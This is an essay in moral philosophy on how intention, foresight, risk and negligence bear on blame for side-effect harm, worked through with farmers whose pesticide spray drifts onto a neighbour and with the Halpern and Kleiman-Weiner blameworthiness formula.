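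Quinn's view gives the right answer about the farmer who covets the land, since he exposes his neighbour to the spray in order to get it, but it also covers some people who seem to do nothing wrong. McIntyre points out that a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation deliberately involves the patient, and that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body as a shield. Quinn could reply that he only asks for a stronger justification in such cases, and that these people have one. The surgeon acts for the patient's own good and the soldier chooses for himself, so neither treats another person as a tool. This seems right, but then the patient's benefit and the soldier's choice explain much of what double effect was supposed to explain.

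Reibetanz (1998) objects to Quinn's explanation of why such harm is worse. She argues that people can act for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable even when they do some of the things double effect is supposed to permit. If those reasons made an act wrong, double effect would forbid acts it was meant to allow.

This makes little difference to Ahmed's case. His neighbour's presence is no use to him, so the illness is a side effect on both Quinn's account and the older one. Ahmed still doesn't have a good enough reason for causing it.

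### Whether the agent's aim affects what is permissible

Many critics accept that the two bombers have different aims but doubt that this makes one raid permissible and the other wrong. Consequentialists reject the distinction on general grounds, but people who are not consequentialists can share this doubt.

Bennett argues that reluctance does not make the tactical bomber better than the terror bomber, who may be reluctant too, since he would gladly lower morale without killing anyone if he could. Both will even be pleased to hear that many civilians have died, the terror bomber because he needs the deaths and the tactical bomber because he takes them as a sign that he hit the factory.

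A defender of the principle can say that if the civilians survive, only the terror bomber has a reason to bomb them again. Bennett answers that this matters only if they might survive, whereas the principle is supposed to distinguish the raids even when the deaths are certain. He is right about imaginary cases where the deaths are certain, but no real pilot is certain of the result, and civilians have good reason to fear a pilot who will return if they survive.

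Knobe's experiments suggested that people's judgments about whether an agent acted wrongly may also affect their judgments about what he intended. McIntyre imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill a workman. If he does it to save five people, most of us would call the death a side effect. If he does it to save a rare wildflower, we may feel inclined to say that he intended the death, though it is no more useful to him than in the first case. If we let our disapproval settle what he intended, we can't then use his intention to explain why he acted wrongly. We can instead ask whether he would have failed if the workman had jumped clear. He would not have failed in either case, so he didn't intend the death in either. Diverting the trolley to save the wildflower was wrong because a flower is not worth a man's life.

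Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon think that an agent's intentions do not settle whether an act is permissible. Thomson's case of a doctor who is confused about her own intention supports this view. According to McIntyre, Scanlon holds that a bad intention can show what was wrong with how someone deliberated without making an otherwise permissible act wrong.

Suppose that Clark has the only working sprayer when locusts threaten the valley's food. He has come to hate his neighbour and will spray only because he hopes it will make the neighbour ill. The valley's residents might well despise him for this, but they would hardly tell him to leave the crop to the locusts until his motives improved.

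In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) thinks that this kind of objection misunderstands double effect. He distinguishes types of act from particular acts. In *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, the legal philosopher David Enoch (2007) takes him to mean that permissibility depends on the intentions someone could have in performing the act, not on the agent's actual intentions. On this reading, Clark may spray against the locusts because somebody could do so without aiming at the neighbour's illness.

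Enoch asks why some acts can be done with an innocent intention and others can't. He thinks the only available answer is that the harm causes the good result in some cases and not in others. But then, he argues, the moral difference no longer depends on intentions. This reply seems fair. FitzPatrick's version gives the right answer about Clark, but it makes what is in Clark's mind irrelevant to whether he may spray. A defender must then explain why the causal order matters so much, and Quinn's idea about using people is probably the best explanation available.

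Enoch's main claim is that, whatever we think about individuals, we have very good reasons to deny that the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm has any moral significance of its own when a state acts. One difficulty is that it is unclear what a state's intention would be. France presumably has no mind if having one requires conscious experience, but perhaps it has one if the right sort of organisation for making decisions is enough. Enoch also suspects that people often decide first what a state is responsible for and only then say what it intended.

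Suppose a ministry licenses a pesticide, expecting it to make fifty farm workers ill each year. If the minister said that nobody intended the illnesses, most people would still want to know what the pesticide was good for and whether a safer one was available. But a ministry that poisoned fifty workers to frighten the rest out of striking would seem much worse. Enoch can partly explain this without giving the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm any weight of its own, because breaking strikes is a bad purpose and such a government would probably go on to poison more people. That may not explain the whole difference, since the workers might feel that their government had used them even if they were sure it would never do so again.

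If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the fact that Ahmed was not aiming at the harm would not even help to show that he was allowed to spray, though it could still affect what we think of him.

### What a person owes after justified harm

Suppose Ahmed sprays to save the valley from the locusts and takes every precaution he can, but his neighbour still falls ill. Ahmed has some obligation to his neighbour because his spray caused the illness, even though he is not to blame for it.

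Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that people can be responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault, mainly because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. Someone who takes such a risk owns it, and also owns the result if things go badly. Adams means that it then falls to that person to do certain things, not that they deserve blame or punishment.

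One of Adams's examples comes from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré. A driver runs over a pedestrian who is entirely at fault for darting into the road. The driver must stop, send for an ambulance and give what help he can. A bystander should help too, but the driver has a stronger duty. Adams explains that the driver was already responsible for protecting other people from his car, and that this responsibility continues after the accident.

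Another example is a building contractor who works carefully but finishes a college dormitory late because of strikes, accidents and bad weather. He still owes the college an explanation and an apology, and he may have to accept less money. Ahmed has no contract with his neighbour, but he similarly owes him an explanation, because the neighbour will want to know why he had to fall ill. Ahmed may hesitate to apologise for doing the right thing, but he can say he is sorry for what he did to his neighbour without saying that he should have acted differently.

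Paying for the damage is partly a matter of fairness. Adams draws on Honoré's idea that whoever stands to gain from a risk should normally bear the losses too, since "heads I win, tails you lose" is unfair. In this case the whole valley gained, so it would be unfair to leave the neighbour with his medical bills, and perhaps also unfair to make Ahmed pay them all. Adams allows people to share such responsibilities and to meet them by buying insurance. Ahmed might find it difficult to insure himself, because the farm policies mentioned earlier exclude damage that the policyholder expects.

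Adams is mostly thinking of risks like driving, where serious harm is unlikely. Ahmed's spraying had a 60% chance of making his neighbour ill, so the neighbour was less like an accident victim than like someone who would probably have to suffer for everybody else's benefit. The high risk strengthens the case for compensating the neighbour. It also means Ahmed could have made arrangements beforehand, such as offering him a place to stay at the other end of the valley.

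Ahmed was right to spray, but something would be wrong with him if he saved the valley and then gave no thought to the man he had made ill. Adams discusses a similar example from Thomas Nagel, in which a man tries to rescue someone from a burning building and drops him from a twelfth-storey window. If the rescuer's hand slipped through no fault of his own, he has no reason to feel guilty, but we would expect him to feel terrible, and not only as a witness would. If he felt nothing about his own part in the death, we might doubt how much he had wanted to succeed.

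But Ahmed should be careful how he expresses it. Adams was a child in America when the atomic bombs fell on Japan. He doesn't blame himself for them, but he thinks he owes the victims enough humility not to turn the conversation from their suffering to his own innocence. At his neighbour's bedside, Ahmed would do better to ask what the neighbour needs than to talk about himself by explaining how much he hated having to spray.

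## How likely and how clearly foreseen the harm must be

The farmers in our examples know that spraying today gives the neighbour a 60% chance of falling ill. People who cause harm seldom know the odds so exactly. Some are certain that the harm will follow, some think it barely possible, and some never think about it. The less a person expected the harm, the better his chance of escaping blame, but not expecting the harm is a different excuse from not wanting it.

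Philosophers tend to analyse foresight as true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, so a person can foresee a harm without knowing that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead of arsenic. He puts it in his wife's tea, and this time it really is arsenic. He doesn't know that it will kill her, because he has no good reason to trust the chemist, but he believes it will, and nobody would excuse him.

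It is harder to say how exact the belief has to be. Suppose a farmer expects the drift to give his neighbour a week of coughing, but it permanently damages the neighbour's lungs. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think an agent is to blame for a harm only if he believed that specific kind of harm might follow. Others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. The first view seems too lenient towards a man who means to break someone's jaw and breaks his cheekbone instead, but the second seems too hard on the farmer, since £2,000 may be a good enough reason to risk a week of coughing. Perhaps the harm the agent expected only has to be about as serious as the harm he caused.

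### Harm that is certain

Suppose the drift was certain to make the neighbour ill. Ahmed would then know that getting his £2,000 would also cause the illness. Since he could have waited, that knowledge is enough to make him answerable for it. His disapproval would matter very little, because he could wish that the world were different but couldn't sensibly hope that his neighbour would stay well.

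Finkelstein (2005), in *Responsibility for Unintended Consequences*, describes a seller about to ship heavily insured cargo on a passenger plane when the buyer cancels the order. Facing ruin, the seller plants a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance. He regrets that the passengers will almost certainly die, but he goes ahead, and they all die. Finkelstein considers this a standard case of responsibility for evil, because terrible conduct often comes from selfishness and indifference rather than malice.

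The bomber is a problem for anyone who accepts three claims that many philosophers have found attractive:

1. People do something intentionally only if they do it for a reason.
2. People do something for a reason only if they do it for the sake of something they want.
3. People are responsible only for what they do intentionally.

Killing the passengers does nothing to get the bomber his money. If all three claims were true, he would not have killed them for a reason, so he would not have killed them intentionally, and he would not be responsible for their deaths.

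Finkelstein gives up the second claim. If someone asked the bomber why he killed the passengers, he could answer that he wanted the insurance money and had to blow up the plane, with the passengers in it, to get it. Suppose that his insurance claim also bankrupted the company, which he had not expected. If someone asked him why he had done that, he could only reply, "Did I do that?" She concludes that people choose the effects they foresee, and that they do everything they choose to do for a reason, and therefore intentionally. But she agrees that the bomber did not *intend* to kill anybody. This makes her account more plausible than Sidgwick's definition, which implies that he did intend to.

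She argues partly that it would sound very odd to say that he did not kill the passengers intentionally. This is weak evidence, because Guglielmo and Malle found that people rarely call a side effect intentional when they can say that the agent caused it knowingly. Her account also has trouble with people like Brown. At one point she says that we can explain an effect by an agent's reasons only if he actually deliberated about it. Brown knew the odds but never thought about his neighbour's health, and he should not escape responsibility because he failed to think about it.

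The simplest solution is to give up the third claim and hold the bomber responsible, like Sidgwick's nihilist, for what he knowingly did, whether or not we call the killing intentional. Finkelstein resists this partly because she wants a principled limit on responsibility. On her account, people are not responsible for harm they did not foresee or thought highly unlikely.

### A formula for probable harm

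At 60%, Ahmed accepts a chance of the illness without being sure of it. If the chance is not worth taking, he is reckless, meaning he knowingly takes an unjustified risk of harm. Finkelstein sees little difference between a harm the agent thinks certain and one he thinks highly likely. She leaves open how to treat a 50% risk, and thinks morality and law do too. It seems more natural for responsibility to increase gradually with the risk.

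Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formula that does this. It compares what the agent did with something else he could have done:

degree of blameworthiness = increase in risk × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

The increase in risk is the probability of the harm given what he did minus its probability given the alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost him. If either figure is negative, it counts as zero. We repeat the calculation for every alternative he had, and the highest result, which is between 0 and 1, is his degree of blameworthiness for the harm.

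The cost matters because we don't usually blame people for refusing to make enormous sacrifices. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame him for doing nothing, even though his inaction made the greatest possible difference to Tom's chances. N determines how much the cost counts. It has to be larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less the cost counts.

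Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure costs in units of the agent's utility, but pounds are adequate for the farmer's case. Let N be £10,000. Spraying today instead of waiting raises the risk by 0.55, and waiting costs an extra £2,000, so the second factor is (10,000 − 2,000) ÷ 10,000, or 0.8. His degree of blameworthiness is 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. If waiting cost £8,000, the second factor would fall to 0.2 and his degree of blameworthiness to 0.11.

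That second figure assumes that waiting is his only alternative. If he could also have cut the risk by 0.3 by leaving the strip along the boundary unsprayed, at a cost of £100, the result for that comparison is 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30. The highest result counts, so the expense of waiting no longer lowers his figure to 0.11. This seems right, because a farmer who can't afford the best precaution should still take a cheaper one.

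The formula also leaves out the five points of risk that he could not have removed by waiting. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. If somebody pulls it, five of them will still die, but the sixth person's chance of dying falls to 20%. Someone who doesn't pull it is to some degree blameworthy for the sixth death but not for the other five.

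### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't include what the agent wants. Ahmed, Brown and Clark all score 0.44, as we would expect if the strong claim were true.

Ahmed's feelings can affect his score only as a cost of spraying, and they raise it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow emotional upheaval to count as a cost of an action. Suppose that spraying makes Ahmed so miserable that he would pay £200 to be rid of the feeling. Waiting then costs him only £1,800 more than spraying, and his score rises to 0.45. It would be perverse to blame him more than Brown because he feels bad about the harm. The model can avoid this result by not counting distress about the harm as a cost, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of costs partly to whoever builds the model.

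Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his action made no difference to that outcome. Louis wants to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance, so he plants a bomb at the restaurant table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He would have planted it even if it could not have hurt Sibella, so he intends to kill only Rufus. But if the bomb is equally likely to kill each of them, then under the formula he is equally blameworthy for both deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that intention also matters to moral responsibility, but they do not try to combine it with blameworthiness and say it is unclear how to do so.

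Ahmed's score depends heavily on N. It would be 0.11 if N were £2,500 and 0.54 if N were £100,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N will vary with the situation and that the choice is somewhat subjective. The formula is therefore useful for comparing people in similar positions, but not for determining how much blame Ahmed deserves.

The score also leaves out how bad the harm is. A workman who throws a brick off a roof to save himself a walk downstairs, thinking it has a 1% chance of killing someone, scores at most 0.01. Because the harm here is a death, we would have to adjust for its seriousness before comparing him with Ahmed.

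Even a very good reason for acting doesn't bring the score to zero. On our earlier figures for permanent lung damage, the extra risk counts for £55,000, so a farmer who would lose £80,000 by waiting could justifiably spray. If N is £100,000, he still scores 0.11. Similarly, someone who diverts a runaway trolley to save five people is, by this definition, fully blameworthy for the death of the one person it hits. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this difficulty and say their word "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible". So the score is best read as measuring how much a person has to answer for, before he gives his justification.

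The measure can go wrong even as a measure of responsibility. Suppose Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black would have made him shoot Smith if he hadn't. If we treat Black as certain to succeed, Jones made no difference to Smith's chances, so he scores zero although he meant to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and add that nobody could really be certain Black would succeed. But most people would hold Jones responsible for the death however reliable Black was.

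Finally, someone has to decide whose probabilities to use. A man who drives home after several beers may honestly think an accident is very unlikely. A doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings may honestly believe it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not use either man's own estimate, and they would judge the doctor by the estimate he should have had. They admit that people would disagree about what a reasonable person's estimate is. This is a serious gap, because the choice of estimate decides whether a careless person is to blame at all.

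### Trusting that the harm will not happen

When a harm is only possible, people often say they trusted it would not happen. This trust is different from disapproval, though the two are easily confused. Ahmed can hate the thought of his neighbour's illness and still expect it, while Clark can like the idea but be quite sure that the wind will drop and prevent it.

Trust can affect blame in a way that dislike of the harm can't, because trust may change how much risk a person believes he is taking. Suppose Ahmed reads a forecast from a good source that the wind is about to drop. He puts the risk at 5% and sprays, but the forecast is wrong. He has a strong excuse, and Clark would have the same excuse if he had read it too.

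If Ahmed still believes that the risk is 60%, then saying "I trusted it would be all right" only means that he hoped for the best. His hope is more sensible than it would be if the illness were certain, since the neighbour has a 40% chance of staying well. But he knows that hoping does not improve the neighbour's chances.

The difficult case is a farmer whose dislike of the harm distorts his judgment. Ahmed might find the thought of the illness so painful that he convinces himself the risk is tiny. Finkelstein holds that someone who underestimates a risk is responsible for the harm only if he would have been responsible had the risk been as small as he thought. Ahmed would then escape responsibility because he was too squeamish to face the facts, while Clark, who faced them, would not.

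One answer is that people who deceive themselves usually still half believe the truth. In a similar example from Ishtiyaque Haji, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan wants to fit in with her libertarian friends and persuades herself that she need not pay her taxes, though she never finds their arguments very convincing. Haji thinks that she remains unconsciously aware that not paying is wrong, and that this is enough for blame. Similarly, if Ahmed would not have let his own daughter play by the neighbour's hedge that afternoon, he did not really believe that the risk was tiny.

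A low probability of harm does not always excuse the agent, even when the estimate is honest. A 1% chance of killing a passer-by is far too high a risk to take to avoid a walk downstairs, though a 1% chance of splashing his coat might be acceptable. Finkelstein reasonably denies that agents are responsible for harms they thought almost impossible. But any higher probability threshold has to depend on how bad the harm is and how easily the agent could have avoided it.

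### The conscientious driver

Some risks are so small that a person may run them without doing anything wrong. Suppose a woman who keeps her car in good repair and always drives carefully is on her way to the cinema when the car veers out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save his life only by throwing a grenade at it. *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (Burri 2020) examines what Jeff McMahan, who devised the case, and Michael Otsuka say about it. McMahan and Otsuka hold that the driver is not to blame but is liable to be killed, meaning that the pedestrian would not wrong her by killing her if he had to. She chose to drive, knowing that driving carries a tiny risk of killing someone, and they think it fairer for her to bear the harm resulting from that choice than for him to bear it.

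They contrast her with a homeowner who flips a light switch in his hall, as he does every evening. Through a freakish series of coincidences, this will cause a flash of lightning in a nearby house and kill his neighbour. They think he is not liable because he could not have foreseen the danger.

Burri points out that it is hard to say what the driver could foresee that the homeowner couldn't. Neither harm was foreseeable if that means it should not surprise us, and both were if it means we can imagine them happening. Nor can we say that the driver's risk was above some threshold. Someone who walks a gentle dog may be unable to tell which side of the threshold he is on. There may be no correct answer, because his risk will look different depending on whether we compare him with everyone who walked a gentle dog in 2018 or over a decade.

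Her solution is to count an activity as foreseeably risky if people may do it only while taking certain precautions. Drivers have to learn to drive, slow down in bad weather and stay sober, whereas nobody has to take precautions before switching on a light. The harm must also come from a danger that the precautions are meant to prevent, so a driver is not responsible if the passing car startles a man on his porch and he has a heart attack. This convincingly separates the two cases, and it also fits the case of the farmer, who has to watch the wind whenever he sprays.

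However, Burri doubts that the driver is liable to be killed. If she and the pedestrian drive equally often, he would have made the same choice, and only bad luck has put her behind the wheel this evening. Or perhaps she drives because walking is painful for her, while he has always loved to walk. In either case, it is far from obvious that fairness favours him. Burri suggests that liability to defensive harm probably depends on culpability instead. Burri may well be right about killing, but the driver would still owe an injured pedestrian the sort of help Adams describes.

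All of these philosophers agree that the driver is not to blame. She is blameless because she took care. A driver who hated the thought of hurting anyone just as much, but had not checked her brakes for three years, would be to blame if they failed. The farmer who waits a week is in much the same position as the careful driver. He still exposes his neighbour to a 5% risk, but if the neighbour falls ill, having waited is a better defence than regret.

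### Choosing not to know

Suppose a sixth farmer, Flynn, suspects that the wind may be too high. He could check the forecast on his phone, but he doesn't, so that he can say afterwards that he did not know. Flynn is wilfully ignorant, meaning that he has noticed there is something to find out and has decided not to.

His ignorance is only partial. Suppose he thinks the day is equally likely to be windy or calm, and that spraying carries a 60% risk of illness in the wind and a 5% risk in calm air. He then believes he is running a 32.5% risk of causing illness, which is enough to make him reckless.

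Flynn's score under the formula depends on which probabilities we use. He could have checked and then waited only if it was windy, which would have cut the risk by 27.5 points at an average cost of £1,000. Using his actual estimates, with N at £10,000, he scores about 0.25. If the day is in fact windy and we use the estimate he would have had after checking, he scores 0.44, the same as Ahmed. The first method lets people nearly halve their blame by not checking, which is a good reason to prefer the second, at least when checking costs nothing.

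Sidgwick wrote that a man who consciously refuses the attention he knows he ought to give seems to deserve punishment as much as if he had intended the harm. This is too severe if it means Flynn is as bad as the farmer who covets the land, since Flynn would be glad to find the air calm. It is more plausible to compare him with the farmers who knew about the wind. If he would have sprayed whatever the forecast, he showed his neighbour no more regard than Brown did.

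If he would have waited after seeing a bad forecast, he seems to care more about his neighbour than Brown does. But that concern also explains why he didn't look. He knew that the forecast might make him wait, and he didn't want to lose £2,000. He could truthfully say that he would never have sprayed if he had known, but that would hardly excuse him, because that is why he avoided finding out.

### Harm that the agent never thought of

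Grant, a seventh farmer, sprays in a high wind without thinking about drift. A reasonable farmer would have thought of it, so Grant is negligent, meaning that he fails to notice or guard against a risk he should have noticed. Because he is unaware of the risk, he does not choose to take it.

Sidgwick would blame Grant only for an earlier wilful neglect of duty, because he considered ordinary carelessness "a purely negative psychological fact". The careless agent fails to observe or reflect on something, and at that moment the failure is involuntary. Sidgwick admitted that we often have no grounds to suppose there was any earlier neglect. He thought only a utilitarian could justify punishment in those cases, as a way of preventing similar harm in future.

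*In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) has an example that fits Sidgwick's view well. Anne, a lifeguard, pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and gives it standard CPR. The infant dies, though it would have lived if she had used the procedure for infants. She didn't know that procedure because she had left her training ten minutes early to smoke, knowing she might miss something important. She did her best at the pool, so if we blame her for the death, it must be because she left the training early.

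Zimmerman and Rosen develop the idea into a much more radical argument. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, starts from the claim that someone who acts from ignorance is culpable only if he is culpable for being ignorant. People can't decide at will what to believe, so if Grant is culpable for not knowing about drift, it must be because of something he did earlier, such as throwing away the instructions that came with the spray. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", because it leaves the agent ignorant. But perhaps Grant threw the instructions away without realising that he ought to read them. Then he is culpable for that only if he was culpable for this earlier ignorance, which would again depend on something he did before that.

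The search can end only when we find an occasion on which Grant did something while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered. Such occasions are probably rare and hard for other people to identify. If the argument is sound, people are often mistaken when they blame one another for carelessness. Rosen thinks the argument also covers moral ignorance. If Clark sincerely thinks there is nothing wrong with endangering a neighbour for £2,000, he is not to blame unless he is to blame for thinking so. The clearest case of blame would be the weak-willed farmer who sprays against his own better judgment, but it is hard to believe that he is to blame and Clark is not.

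The argument seems to demand too much awareness. If Anne told herself that ten minutes would do no harm, she never consciously believed that leaving was wrong, so by Rosen's standard she too has an excuse. Yet she knew she was taking a risk with what she would learn, and that seems enough to blame her. Alexander Guerrero similarly argues that someone unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, because people ought to be cautious when they might do harm. Other critics object that if only conscious beliefs counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing.

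Followers of Strawson reject the argument more completely. They think a person is culpable for his ignorance whenever it is due to a lack of moral concern, even if he never realised he should find out more (Wieland 2020, *Ethics of ignorance*). On this view, Grant would be to blame if he never thought of drift because he never considers his neighbour.

### Blame without awareness

People sometimes forget things they care about very much. In an example from George Sher, Alessandra goes to collect her children from school on a hot day and leaves the family's dog, Sheba, in the van. She is usually back in a few minutes, but this time a quarrel about a punishment takes hours to sort out, and she forgets the dog. When she returns, Sheba is unconscious from the heat.

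Sher thinks Alessandra is to blame even though she cared about the dog. Leaving Sheba for a few minutes was not wrong, so she had neglected no earlier duty, but in his view she could and should have remembered. Perhaps she forgot because of her devotion to her children and her anxiety about conflict. Whatever made her forget is part of what makes her the person she is, so the failure comes from her in much the same way as a choice would.

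Critics attack this last step. Neil Levy accepts that people are probably responsible only for what originates in them, but objects that this does not show they are responsible for everything that does. Alessandra's forgetting is no evidence of a bad attitude to the dog. Sher accepts that the traits that led to it need not be faults, which makes it harder to see why they should count against her.

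Another objection to blaming her is that she had no control over what she did, because nobody can guard against a danger they are unaware of. Greenberg (2024), in *Could've known better*, replies that this claim is ambiguous. Nobody can guard against a danger *while remaining* unaware of it, just as nobody can leave a house while its only door remains shut. But a person inside can still leave by opening the door. Similarly, someone who hasn't noticed a danger may still be able to guard against it, if they can notice it.

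Greenberg's main example is an anaesthetist, Adomako, whose patient died during an operation after an oxygen tube came loose. An alarm sounded, and Adomako spent several minutes looking for the cause without checking the tube. An expert said that a competent anaesthetist should have recognised the problem within 15 seconds. Greenberg's opponents might say that Adomako had the general ability to notice such things but could not use it just then. Greenberg replies that this would be true if something had interfered, as when a wasp distracts a man and he steps on someone's picnic, but that merely being unaware does not count as interference.

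Greenberg is right that ignorance does not by itself show that a person lacked control. But this does not prove that Alessandra is to blame, since a person can fail to use an ability through no fault of their own. Finkelstein would still object that she never chose to leave the dog in danger. Ordinary judgments seem to favour Sher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2019 study by Samuel Murray and colleagues suggests that people judging someone who forgot something look mainly at whether he had a fair opportunity to remember, and less at how much he cared. But Levy thinks such judgments are unreliable, because people see a bad result and wrongly infer that the person did not care.

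Whichever of them is right, Alessandra can say that she would have gone straight back to the van if she had thought of Sheba. Ahmed can't say anything similar, because he had his neighbour in mind and sprayed anyway. On a theory like Strawson's, Alessandra's attitude may clear her completely, though only because she was also unaware of the danger. An owner who forgot her dog because she had never cared much about it would have been just as unaware, and most people would probably blame her more.

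## How consequentialists judge the act and the person

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, and they count a side effect as much as an intended effect of the same size, so they reject the distinction on which double effect depends. The agent's desires matter to them mainly when they judge the person, and they disagree about how.

### The farmer's sum

Suppose this time that the illness is serious but the neighbour will recover, and that we value the harm at £10,000. If the farmer sprays today, the 60% chance of illness gives an expected cost of £6,000. If he waits, the 5% chance gives an expected cost of £500 and the delay costs him £2,000, for a total of £2,500. Waiting is better by £3,500, so spraying is wrong.

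If waiting cost £8,000, its total would be £8,500 and spraying would be right, although the farmer's blameworthiness would still be 0.11 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Spraying becomes right once waiting costs more than £5,500, the expected cost of the extra 55 percentage points of risk.

These sums assume that he can only spray or wait. If he can also leave the strip along the boundary unsprayed, losing £100 and cutting the risk to 30%, that option totals £3,100. That is worse than waiting when the delay costs £2,000, but much better than waiting or spraying the whole field when the delay costs £8,000. With this option available, a farmer who can't afford to wait would still act wrongly if he sprayed right up to the boundary.

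Ahmed's disapproval changes none of these totals. He, Brown and Clark expose the neighbour to the same risk for the same £2,000, so their acts are equally wrong. The farmer who covets the land does no more harm than they do by exposing his neighbour to a 60% risk. A consequentialist may worry more about what the farmer will do next, but that worry is not a judgment about this act. Consequentialists also count harm that results from somebody else's choice. Bernard Williams thought this made people responsible for far too much.

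Utilitarians, who measure consequences by happiness or well-being, do have to count the farmers' feelings as pleasant or unpleasant experiences. If spraying would make Ahmed miserable, he has a small extra reason to wait, and if the illness would please Clark, he has a small extra reason to spray. It is hard to believe that Clark's enjoyment gives him a better case for spraying than Ahmed has, and a consequentialist who doesn't measure everything by happiness can refuse to count it. Feelings like these are unlikely to outweigh a difference of £3,500 anyway.

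None of this would persuade Anscombe, who thought some acts were wrong whatever the consequences of refusing to do them. In 1912, the philosopher G. E. Moore found it self-evident that it is always wrong to do something when you know that an alternative would leave the world better on the whole. He admitted that, beyond appealing to its self-evidence, he had no way to refute someone who clearly understood this principle and rejected it.

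Consequentialists also disagree about whether to apply the test to acts or to rules. *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (Smart, 1956) contrasts "extreme" utilitarians such as Bentham, Sidgwick and Moore, who test each act by its own consequences, with "restricted" utilitarians, who generally test acts by rules and rules by the consequences of adopting them. If a rule against spraying in high winds works best overall, a restricted utilitarian would want the farmer to keep it even on a day when waiting costs £8,000. Smart objects that this gives the rule an authority it should not have when breaking it would have better consequences.

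But he also warns that people miscalculate in their own favour. A man who is thinking about divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. A farmer doing this calculation is likely to exaggerate the cost of delay and underestimate the drift. Even an extreme utilitarian might therefore advise him to follow the rule instead of calculating.

### Actual, expected and foreseeable consequences

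The farmer's calculation uses the risks he knew about when he decided, but Moore thought that right and wrong depend on what actually happens. If Ahmed sprays and his neighbour stays well, Ahmed still has his £2,000, so by Moore's standard he acted rightly.

Moore knew that his view might sound outrageous, since it implies that a man who takes every possible care can act wrongly because of an unforeseeable accident, and that a man who does what he expects to turn out badly can act rightly by luck. He answered that we confuse acting wrongly with deserving blame. We would naturally say that the careful man is not to blame, which is different from saying that he acted rightly. In the same way, Ahmed can deserve severe blame for doing what was in fact the right thing.

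Moore also considered what to tell someone who has not yet acted. He thought that if all the evidence favours waiting, we are justified in telling the farmer that he ought to wait, because that is probably true, though it may turn out to be false.

This answer does not cover every case. Suppose a farmer has two unlabelled drums of weedkiller. One is harmless to people and the other will certainly make his neighbour ill if he uses it, but he can't tell which is which. For £300 he can buy a new drum of the harmless kind. Buying it certainly won't have the best results, because using the harmless drum he already owns would save £300. By Moore's standard, buying it is therefore certainly wrong, yet it is obviously what he ought to do. Moore cannot say here that the farmer probably ought to buy it, because on his theory we know that is false.

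Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, avoids the problem by calling an act "right" if it in fact produces the best results and "rational" if it is likely to do so on the evidence available to the agent. Buying the fresh drum is then rational but not right.

Smart acknowledges that "likely to produce the best results" also needs care. A choice that will probably turn out best can still be irrational, because the value of each possible result has to be weighted by its probability. Suppose the risk from spraying today were only 40%. Spraying would then probably turn out best, since the neighbour would probably stay well and the farmer would keep his £2,000. But the risk would count for £4,000, against a total of £2,500 for waiting, so the rational choice would be to wait.

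The judgment also depends on whether we use the evidence the farmer had or the beliefs he formed from it. Grant, who sprayed in a high wind without thinking about drift, expected no harm, so by his own expectations he did nothing wrong. But he could see the trees bending, so the harm was foreseeable, and by that standard he did act wrongly. Grant's choice is irrational by Smart's definition, which refers to the available evidence. Smart would even call a farmer irrational if he reached a sensible conclusion by bad reasoning, because he was only lucky to reach it.

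Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, explains why many consequentialists have moved away from Moore's view. They accept that a theory of right action must be one on which "an agent could reasonably be deemed responsible for acting rightly or wrongly". Nobody ought to save a drowning man several miles away by teleporting to him, and nobody ought to save a life by beating Karpov at chess if he doesn't know the winning moves, even if he could physically make them. If people can't be responsible for results they could not have known about, those results can't make their acts right or wrong.

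Mason lists Bentham, Mill, Smart and Frank Jackson among those who judge acts by their prospects, and cites Fred Feldman for a view that judges them from the agent's own perspective. Smart doesn't fit the list neatly, since he reserves the word "right" for actual results. Jackson judges acts by their prospects because he thinks a guide to action has to be present in some way to the agent's mind. The example of the farmer with the unlabelled drums supports this, because the instruction "use the harmless one" doesn't help him choose a drum.

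However, the philosopher James Lenman has pointed out a difficulty for consequentialists who make this move. The effects of an act go on for centuries. If the neighbour is ill in June, his daughter may stay at home and never meet the man she would have married, which would change a whole line of descendants. Smart compares remote effects to ripples on a pond, which soon die away, and assumes that the good and bad ones are likely to cancel out. Lenman objects that consequentialists say all these effects matter but judge acts by the tiny fraction they can see. One unsatisfactory reply is that the visible part is all we can manage. Mason compares this to wanting to go to Spain, finding it too far, and hanging around at the railway station instead.

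The difficulty does not excuse the farmer. He has no reason to think that the illness will have better remote effects than good health would, and he has every reason to think that the illness itself will be bad. But the difficulty does suggest that consequentialists need a reason to focus on foreseeable harm other than that it is representative of all an act's consequences.

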